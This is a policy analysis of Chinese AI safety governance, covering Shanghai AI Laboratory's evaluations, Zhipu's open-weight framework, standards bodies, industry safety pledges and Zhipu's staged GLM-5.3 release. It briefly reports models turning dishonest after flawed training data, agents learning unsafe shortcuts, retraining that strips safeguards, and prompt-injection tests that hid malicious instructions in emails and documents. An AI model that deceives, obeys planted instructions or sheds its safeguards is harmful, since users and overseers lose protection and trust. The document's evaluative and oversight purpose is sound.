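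For cyberattacks, Liu and colleagues expanded their set of simulated targets to 32. They also used an existing set of hacking puzzles. Models solved the easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. Models that failed at first rarely found and corrected their mistakes. These results were soon outdated, as Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights six months later because of the model's hacking ability.

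The results on deception are more worrying for companies that retrain models. When 1 to 5 per cent of the training examples were flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly. Liu and colleagues also studied agents that build up memories and make their own tools as they work. These agents could learn unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

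Some findings were more encouraging. A new training method reduced the shift in models' opinions under manipulation by up to 62 per cent without making the models less capable. Agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. Zhipu, Moonshot or Alibaba could use several of these results, but they would have to repeat the tests on their own unreleased models to inform a release decision.

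### What companies took from the framework

There is little public evidence that the framework or the test results changed what any company did. The laboratory tested models that were already available, so its results came too late to affect their release. Nothing public suggests that any company gave the laboratory a model to test before release, or changed a release because of its results. Zhou's publication list at Tsinghua describes the 2025 report, listed under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but names neither the institutions nor any company.

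The laboratory's own record is also incomplete, because neither round of tests included any of the models it builds. It has shown that it can evaluate other developers' models against its framework, which is easier than withholding its own.

The nearest thing to company uptake came in November 2026, when Zhipu and Concordia AI published the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. Three of its eight contributors work at Zhipu. They and their co-authors adopted the laboratory's red and yellow lines and its six stages, but changed the measures that depend on a company keeping control of its model:

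| Zone | Laboratory's framework | Zhipu and Concordia AI's version for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy routinely and monitor | Release the weights in full, provided that even versions without safeguards pose an acceptable risk |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and control deployment | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer the model only through company servers while evaluating a weight release |
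| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend or postpone the release; if the weights are already public, rely on measures by others, such as hosting platforms |

A company can't check users or filter requests once a model's weights are public, so Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most dangerous version that others could make from the model. Before release, they say, the developer should retrain the model to remove its safeguards and bring out as much dangerous capability as possible. Even an attacker without the skill to do this could download a version whose safeguards someone else had removed.

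They acknowledge that current defences are weak. Attackers have recovered supposedly deleted knowledge by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the data before training seems to last longer, though users can still supply the missing information later.

Tse and colleagues added a fourth consideration, society's ability to withstand harm. The same model could be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and checks on DNA orders, but unacceptable in one without them. This is a sensible way to describe risk, but it is awkward to apply to open weights because a company can't release them only to well-prepared countries.

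Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter measures for models well below that level. This could suit Chinese companies, because a company well behind OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that its model adds little danger. Tse and colleagues partly answer that argument by warning that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

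They left loss of control out of their detailed analysis because they found no substantial evidence that the risk is greater with open weights than with closed release. One could object that containment is part of the risk, and that shutting down all copies of a model, as the Ditchley statement called for, is impossible once its weights are open.

The document is advice for developers in general and includes no promise from Zhipu to test its next model. Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by overall judgement, so outsiders would find it hard to show that Zhipu had crossed one. The document therefore falls short of a company safety framework, though it is much closer to one than anything the AI Safety Index found at Zhipu a few months earlier.

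Tse and colleagues do give one real example, the release of GLM-5.3. Zhipu first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This happened in August, three months before the document appeared, so the document cannot have caused the staged release. The laboratory's earlier framework might have influenced it, but Tse and colleagues do not say it did.

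### Zhou's seat on the national standards body

Zhou can also reach companies as chair of the AI safety working group at TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards. TC260 set up the group, WG9, in March 2026. Before then, a group that also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing did most of this work.

His four vice-chairs all come from state bodies concerned with security or testing: the national cyber-emergency team, the testing institute CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European standards project in China, counts 89 organisations in the wider membership, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

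At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published four days later covered the grading of AI applications, assessments of how mature a company's safety work is, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. None was specifically about catastrophic risk, though work on agents can overlap with work on loss of control.

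The overlap is clearest in a proposed mandatory standard for agent applications, which the internet regulator requested. The state-owned telecoms company China Mobile is leading the drafting. According to SESEC, the standard covers human intervention in high-risk operations, monitoring, and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that nobody has clearly defined an agent and that binding rules could hold back a young technology. WG9 is also working on a mandatory standard for human-like AI services, which its leaders expect TC260 to publish in April 2027.

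Interest in the group grew quickly. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's second plenary meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed standards.

Companies would have to comply with a mandatory standard, unlike the laboratory's framework. But Zhou has to share decisions with security agencies, and some of the most important requests come from the regulator. A requirement to test whether models give help with pathogens before they are released would be better evidence of his influence than his chairmanship, but the group's announced priorities don't include one.

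Others at the laboratory try to influence officials more directly. Wang Yingchun, a researcher there, wrote a commentary for the internet regulator's website supporting official guidance on AI safety. He called the move from preventing particular risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025), and included humanity's long-term survival among the aims.

### Why this is easier for a laboratory

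Unlike Zhipu or Moonshot, the laboratory does not depend on selling a chatbot or access to a model. If its researchers put an Alibaba model in the yellow zone, they can publish the result as research without losing customers. Alibaba would have to explain the same finding to customers and regulators, and the framework might require it to withhold a model that its competitors were about to match.

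Research bodies can also support work that may prove inconclusive. Zhou told Fan and Jiang that the laboratory gives young researchers extra computing power and staff for uncertain ideas without requiring long applications. He also counts a failed idea as a success, because it saves other researchers from pursuing something that doesn't work. A company can fund research on the same terms, but will find it harder to justify when the same engineers and chips could help finish its next product.

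State backing may make it awkward for the laboratory to say that a successful Chinese open-weight model should have stayed closed. The laboratory contributes to national goals in science and AI, and Zhou, who leads it, described China's policy on development and safety as consistent and responsible. However, the laboratory has criticised both Chinese and foreign models in its published test results.

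The companies' main advantage is that their staff can examine a model before anyone else has it, inspect the training data, and test versions without safeguards. They can also stop a release. If a company and the laboratory jointly tested an unreleased model and agreed beforehand what result would delay its release, the framework would directly affect a release decision. Zhipu's work with Concordia AI is a step in that direction, but there is no public example yet of the laboratory taking part in such a test.

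## The national safety association and the companies' joint pledges

Zhou's laboratory is one of the eight institutions, none of them companies, that founded CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The companies made their safety promises separately, in two sets of voluntary commitments. CAICT, the state testing institute, is the main link between the association and the companies. It helped found CnAISDA and runs the secretariat of the industry alliance behind the Chinese pledge.

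### How the scientists built CnAISDA

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Britain invited China, which was controversial. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, describe how a small group of Chinese experts with government connections then worked towards a Chinese counterpart modelled on Britain's institute.

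At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Some people took this as a sign that a Chinese institute was coming, though the official explanation of the decision covered jobs, privacy and international norms rather than loss of control over AI.

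Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi announced one network in June 2024, described another at the United Nations in September, and later led a municipal institute in Beijing. The government ultimately did not have to choose between them, because CnAISDA is a coalition whose members keep their own identities and work.

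CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that other countries' institutes had already formed an international network that did not initially include China. Xue introduced the association and Yao gave a keynote speech, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The association's most prominent champion was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a security research centre at Tsinghua. She promoted it at another Paris event and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*.

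The eight founders are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (which Yao leads), CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Singer and colleagues were most surprised by the last, which belongs to the industry ministry, has little connection to AI, and supports more than twenty industry bodies. They suggest it may be there to speak for development and balance the members who worry about safety.

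The association's name also reflects this balance. In English "safety" comes before "development", and in Chinese the order is reversed.

### What the association can do

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in conversations with other countries' institutes. In October 2025 Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that it isn't trying to change how engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou work. The British institute, by contrast, started with a budget of £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff, who test models for dangerous capabilities.

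Some CnAISDA members do test models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports show. But CnAISDA itself imposes no requirements on Chinese developers, so a company can ignore it without penalty.

Its founding document nevertheless called for scientific consensus on red lines, "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It was aimed mainly at governments and safety institutes, and contained few requests to companies beyond sharing information and cooperating on standards and research.

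Fu's article shows how hard it would be to apply the document to Chinese companies. She conceded that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but defended them against Yoshua Bengio's warnings by arguing that openness helps people find problems. Her argument is reasonable for flaws that a developer can fix in the next version, but finding problems does not help much if the released version is one of the dangerous models whose spread CnAISDA wanted to curb.

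The association has official support, although its exact place in the bureaucracy is unclear. Huo Fupeng of the state planning agency said in July 2025 that the association's members had set it up "with the support of the government", which Concordia AI identified as the first public confirmation by an official. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA will matter mostly because it gives its members more political weight. They point to a Politburo study session in April 2025 whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. The timing is consistent with CnAISDA having had some influence, but several of these experts were advising the government long before it existed, so it is hard to credit the association in particular.

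### Where CnAISDA stands in late 2026

CnAISDA's most visible work has been at the World AI Conference. In July 2025 it organised a three-hour session there, the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. A year later it held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with more than 70 participants from universities, think tanks, companies, foreign delegations and embassies. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three main risks.

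The technical work on the programme came from the members. Yao and his colleague Xu Wei presented Tsinghua's safety benchmarks and automated evaluations, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading the maturity of safety work. The maturity model could eventually affect companies, because the standards committee TC260 has made maturity assessment one of its priorities for 2026. CnAISDA itself planned to advance research on evaluation, promote standards and keep up exchanges with foreign institutes. There is little public sign that it has acquired staff, a budget or a testing programme of its own since October 2025.

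CnAISDA also has a potential rival in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China launched WAICO in Shanghai two days before the meeting, with 29 founding countries including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that such an organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

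That had not happened by July, when CnAISDA still described itself as representing China among the world's safety research institutions. The two could coexist, with WAICO dealing with governments and CnAISDA with other institutes. But the goals that Premier Li Qiang's government first announced for WAICO were mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. If WAICO attracts most of the official attention, the scientists may find it harder to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda.

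Even a better-funded CnAISDA would need someone with authority to act on its findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a parallel but differently structured problem in Washington, where no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

### What the Seoul Commitments require

The pledges involve the companies more directly. Yao, Zhang and Xue asked for "if-then" commitments in their *Science* article, published on 20 May 2024. The next day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to similar commitments at a summit in Seoul.

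The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies must assess a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They must define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They must also say how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is good enough, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

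The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some months behind could argue that its models fall outside them. Companies may also withhold details that would create risks or reveal sensitive commercial information, though they should still share these with trusted parties such as their own government. A Chinese company could therefore comply in part by reporting privately to Beijing, but it would still have to publish the framework.

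Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined around the time of the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February that the British government had added more Chinese companies to its list. The summit began three days later, so the newcomers signed almost exactly when their frameworks were due and could fairly have asked for more time.

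### How the Chinese pledge differs

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of domestic commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance on 24 December 2024. A group led by the state planning agency set up the alliance in 2017, according to CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*. The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and its secretary-general is Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT.

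The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list, also signed, so they have made both sets of promises. Moonshot has signed neither.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses, which overlap with the Seoul text on some subjects more than others:

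| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts before each release or update; evaluations emphasise reasoning and uses such as education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Name a responsible leader and set up specialised teams |
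| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting a model | Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No provision |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on its implementation | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain how governments, academics and others take part in assessing risks | General promise to accept oversight by "all stakeholders" |
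| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Protect training and user data; test infrastructure for weaknesses; prepare for incidents |
| Open-source models | No separate provision | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Give priority to the societal risks of frontier models | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |

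The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul text in places. It calls for specialised teams and a named leader, whereas a company can meet the Seoul clause on responsibilities by adding safety to existing managers' duties. The Chinese text also covers open-source releases, which matter more to DeepSeek and Alibaba than to OpenAI, but it does not specify which measures are appropriate.

The Chinese commitments differ most from the Seoul Commitments on risk thresholds and on when a company must hold a model back. If a company finds that its new model substantially helps a novice make a pathogen, under the Seoul Commitments it should already have said publicly whether that result is tolerable. If the result is not tolerable and the safeguards fail, the company must hold the model back. Under the Chinese commitments, it has to identify the risk and have some process for reducing it. It could set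 its "baseline" at a 95 per cent refusal rate and release the model while still meeting those commitments.

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the wording is identical. He plausibly suggests that the Chinese text left out red lines because Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and was wary of appearing to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. However, he probably overstates how similar the texts are on testing. He says both texts commit companies to red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese clause does not mention severe threats.

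The China Media Project is much more sceptical of the Chinese pledge. It notes that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the national standards on generative AI, which had been in draft since at least February 2024. It argues that when these companies promised safety tests, they probably meant something like the standards' question bank, which emphasises political content. The pledge does not mention political content, and its reference to "uncontrollable elements" goes beyond filtering. But the testing clause is loose enough that a company could satisfy it with the tests it already runs for the regulator.

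The pledge could still lead to binding rules. Singer notes that recommendations and a joint pledge from the alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for such rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the absence of thresholds would matter even more, because officials might leave them out of the regulations too.

### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT, an institute of the industry ministry, followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluations. According to Concordia AI, CAICT referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks. So the companies could see what a more demanding answer would look like.

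In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance opened a website with only short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. Concordia AI called the disclosures "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into what individual companies did. A list of common practices may show that companies in general have safety teams or test their models, but an outsider can't learn from it whether DeepSeek has two people working on safety or fifty, or whether any of them has tested a model for help with pathogens.

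The practices are therefore better evidence of ordinary product and data safety than of work on catastrophic risk. Four of the six clauses they illustrate are about organisation, general testing, data and infrastructure, and a company can fulfil all four without testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI follows frontier safety closely and would probably have mentioned any thresholds or tests for weapons-related knowledge. The companies may have told CAICT more in private, since it had asked specifically about teams and datasets.

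The website also listed five new signatories, which brought the total to 22. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models.

### The dispute over the second version

CAICT and other CnAISDA members presented a revised text at the association's session on 26 July 2025. The first five clauses stayed almost the same. A new seventh clause promises international cooperation, along with public education and training.

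The sixth clause changed most. Under the new wording, companies should prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. The clause does not specify the fields or situations, which could include biological weapons, a risk the old wording did not obviously cover. But the revision removed the reference to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the first version came to mentioning loss of control.

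Elmgren, Singer and Guest described the revised text as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent". A reader commenting on their article in AI Frontiers called this highly misleading, arguing that the revised text was the alliance's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed, seven months after signing the first commitments, how they had carried them out.

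CAICT's announcement mostly supports the reply about signatures. CAICT published CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) without a list of signatories. The text says that members of CnAISDA launched the framework, and no company is a member. CAICT said it would next work with "signatory companies" to implement the framework through disclosure, testing and verification. DeepSeek was still among the original 17 on the new website, so there is no sign that it had withdrawn.

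The document is a code of conduct in which the parties promise to name safety leaders and test models before release, so "work plan" is not quite the right description either. Concordia AI treated it as an updated version of the commitments, and it is unclear whether the five new companies signed the old text or the new one, so Elmgren, Singer and Guest had some reason to see a second round. Still, DeepSeek's absence from a list that CAICT did not publish is weak evidence of the company's attitude to safety.

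The reply doesn't address their more important criticism, that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. DeepSeek's contribution to the July disclosures also doesn't help it much if those disclosures were too general to show what the company had done.

### Compliance by late 2026

The Seoul promise is fairly easy to check because it required a public document by a set date. Ten months after that date, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed 12 companies with published frameworks (METR, 2025). None was Chinese, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were all missing.

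Signatories from outside China were also missing from METR's list. Ten of the original 16 were on it. The other six were IBM and Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented, which conflicts with the institute's own finding in July 2026. The earlier entry may have relied on what Zhipu told the institute, as some other entries in the same table did. Zhipu's later guidance on open weights is only advice, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. MiniMax and 01.AI do not appear to have published frameworks since METR's count.

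Western companies have been retreating from the hardest part of the promise, which is to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to do so, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outsiders could spot this because the companies had published their thresholds. A Chinese company with no published thresholds could weaken or drop its commitment without outsiders noticing.

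It is much harder to say whether companies have kept the Chinese commitments, which set no deadline, define no severe risks and carry no penalty. Almost any large company with a content-safety department could claim to comply. Testing the signatories' models would be one independent check. Concordia AI reports that CAICT tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. That suggests companies were either missing a fairly well-known danger in their testing before release or not fixing it, though some of the models may have come from companies that never signed.

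CAICT could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing each company's answers to its March 2025 questions, with sensitive details removed. Even a list of which signatories had a team working on catastrophic risk, and which had tested for it, would be more informative than the 43 practices.

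## Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua

Zhipu should show whether closeness to the worried scientists changes how a company behaves, because its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua, where Yao, Zhang and Xue also teach. In a letter to staff published in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), Tang wrote that the company grew out of a laboratory and still follows its methods. In 2006 his group was running an academic search engine on a single desktop computer. They worked on the search engine for ten years and have worked on large language models for almost as long.

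Yao leads a separate institute and Xue works on policy, so Tang can be their colleague without taking their advice. Since listing in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, Zhipu has also had shareholders to satisfy. Its market value briefly reached 1.2 trillion Hong Kong dollars in June, although its annual revenue was about 700 million yuan, according to 华商韬略's *1.2万亿！中国团队，挑战美国最强AI，一战封神* (2026). Investors who pay that much are counting on future models, which gives the company a strong reason to keep releasing new ones.

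### What Tang says about superintelligence

Tang's letter, dated 11 July 2026, describes a two-year plan to put research ahead of short-term revenue. He regards the path to superintelligence as irreversible. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combined intelligence of all humanity, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Beyond AGI, he expects AI to begin learning what a self is, then to develop human emotions and eventually consciousness.

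The plan has four parts: tasks that last for months or years, large groups of autonomous agents, AI that trains itself, and safety. To develop AI that trains itself, Zhipu would let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, isolated from the outside world. Tang wants this to free AI's progress from the physical limits of human engineers. In the same month, Xue called AI that improves itself without human engineers "a stage that must be avoided".

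Tang presents faster progress without engineers as a goal, but Xue describes it as the danger. Tang also did not say what result would make Zhipu stop.

Tang wrote that safety was the part he most wanted to emphasise. In his view, work on superintelligence must advance together with work on "superalignment", which means making AI far more capable than people act in line with human aims. This resembles Zhou Bowen's 45-degree principle, and like Zhou, Tang did not explain what should happen if safety falls behind.

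Tang's letter contains two fairly specific ideas. The first is to build human ethics, social norms and national laws into a model's values instead of adding filters afterwards. That might make a model harder to misuse, but people may still be unable to correct or shut down a model that obeys the law. Tang also wrote that AI must serve national strategy, so his idea of safety seems to combine several meanings of *anquan*.

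Tang's second idea is to spend resources on the order of 10 billion on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. He did not state a currency or say how much of this would be computing power. If he meant yuan, the sum is about 14 times Zhipu's annual revenue as reported by 华商韬略. Spending that much could bring Zhipu much closer to devoting a third of its research budget to safety, as Yao, Zhang and Xue asked for in *Science*. So far this is only a plan, and Zhipu could make it easier to check by listing safety spending separately in its annual reports.

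Tang addressed the letter to outside "partners" as well as staff, three days after the first restrictions on selling Zhipu's shares expired, so he may have been writing partly for investors. The letter is good evidence that he knows the arguments about superintelligence and takes them seriously enough to repeat them, but weaker evidence of what his staff do, especially since he ended by saying that not reaching the summit would be failure.

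### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

Zhipu's answers to the AI Safety Index survey are more informative about its practice, though the Future of Life Institute did not verify them. The institute collected its evidence before Tang wrote his letter, and its questionnaire still listed GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's leading model, so some answers may describe an older release.

| Subject | Zhipu's answer |
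|---|---|
| Safety team | A "Safety Center" with at least ten full-time technical staff, working on immediate product safety |
| Safety framework | None published yet |
| Plan for keeping AGI controllable | Exists internally; unpublished because the field is changing fast and solutions are uncertain |
| Independent testing before release | None commissioned |
| Tests of models retrained for dangerous tasks | Partial, covering only deceptive alignment and autonomy |
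| Notifying authorities of an unacceptable risk | Written policy to tell a regulator promptly, with no provision for telling the public |
| Emergency response | All five measures on the institute's list, including a live drill in the past year |
| Models used inside the company | Formal risk management, less strict than for public release; filters, logs and live monitoring |

The institute had asked companies about teams that mainly do technical safety research, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term work such as interpretability. Zhipu listed only the Safety Center, whose work includes classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to drop its refusals). The team may have grown since, and researchers elsewhere in the company may work on longer-term risks. But by its own description, Zhipu had no team working mainly on catastrophic risk, so it does not meet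 the first test of safety practice.

The team also looks small beside the rest of the company's research effort. The technical report on the GLM-5 models lists more than 150 authors, with Tang last. Some may be students or outside collaborators, so the comparison is rough.

Zhipu also fails the second test because it has not published a policy with thresholds. It had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. The institute's earlier edition listed one as published, which conflicts with the later edition, but Zhipu's answer largely settles the conflict.

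Zhipu's reason for withholding the AGI plan is not very convincing. A fast-changing field is a good reason to revise a plan often, and a company can publish a plan with its uncertainties marked. Withholding details that could help an attacker would be more understandable, but Zhipu did not give that reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished plan is a detailed set of tests or a short statement of intentions.

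Zhipu's policy on notifying a regulator is stronger than OpenAI's, since OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify anyone. However, the question was about models that exceed a company's own threshold for unacceptable risk, and Zhipu has published no such threshold. Only the company, and perhaps its regulator, can therefore know when the duty applies. The institute's reviewers also criticised Zhipu for deferring too much to government guidance on existential risk.

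Zhipu said that in an emergency it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and quickly restrict what a model can do, and that it had tested both. It also reported having a written emergency plan, with a named commander and a duty roster, and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. These measures are useful for models on Zhipu's own servers, but they can't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and Zhipu gives away the weights of its best models.

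The answers on internal use matter more for loss of control, because a model could cause trouble inside the company before its release. The layout of the institute's table leaves some doubt about whose answers these are, but they are probably Zhipu's, since the institute's summary praises the company's "internal-deployment threat mitigation". The measures include keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days and analysing them for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. If Zhipu does this thoroughly, it is the survey's best evidence that a company is working on loss of control.

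Zhipu reported testing retrained models for deception and autonomy, but not for the biological, chemical or cyber risks that outsiders with the weights could most directly exploit. For an open-weight developer, this is the most worrying answer, because users can retrain a downloaded model to get better at a dangerous task as well as to stop refusing it.

Months later, Zhipu and Concordia AI advised other developers to test the most dangerous version anyone could make from a model. If Zhipu has since started doing this itself, it could easily show this by publishing the results for its next model.

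### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

GLM-5.2 did fairly well on one of the safety tests, in which testers tried to hijack agents running on the model by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the publicly available attacks worked. The model also seemed to withstand more rounds of tailored attack than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed American ones. CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own on this kind of security.

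The safety nonprofit SaferAI found much weaker protection against misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model was only a few months behind the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its ability on those subjects.

The two results are compatible. Resisting a hijacker protects the user, while refusing a dangerous request protects other people from the user. Businesses that run agents will pay for protection against hijacking, so Zhipu has a commercial reason to work on it. It has much less commercial reason to make its models refuse dangerous biology requests, especially when users can remove those refusals from downloaded weights.

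### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights. It gave selected security partners access first, then opened the model to customers through its servers on 19 August, as 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports. Zhipu released the weights on 28 August. It had also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

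The company's grounds were the model's hacking ability. Its own tests compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming security flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
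| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Attack-building tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was only moderately better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, but more than twice as good at building attacks. The larger improvement is more useful to criminals, who need attacks that work, than to defenders, who mostly need to find flaws so they can fix them.

In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, plausibly reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that Zhipu meant to make the model better at finding flaws, but it became better at exploiting them than the company had intended.

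So a capability test seems to have delayed Zhipu's release of the weights. The company cited its own security assessments, and the reports by Axios, Reuters and IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) mention no order from a Chinese regulator. Officials could still have been involved privately. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

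The delay hurt Zhipu, but not much, because it could sell access to the model for most of the two weeks, at the same price as GLM-5.2. Zhipu had announced the approximate release date before finishing its assessments, so if it had found a serious problem in the second week, it would have had to break a public promise or release the model anyway. The model card reports hacking scores but no results from the safety assessment, so outsiders can't tell what the two weeks of testing found or changed.

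Once Zhipu released the weights, the restriction to verified users no longer applied to people who could run the model themselves. Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how they modified or used it. Hugging Face's page for the model later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

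Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, together with its weights while it was still holding back the weights of GLM-5.3, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha. Skipping the delay for Flash could be reasonable if it is much worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, but a published threshold would let outsiders judge whether it is.

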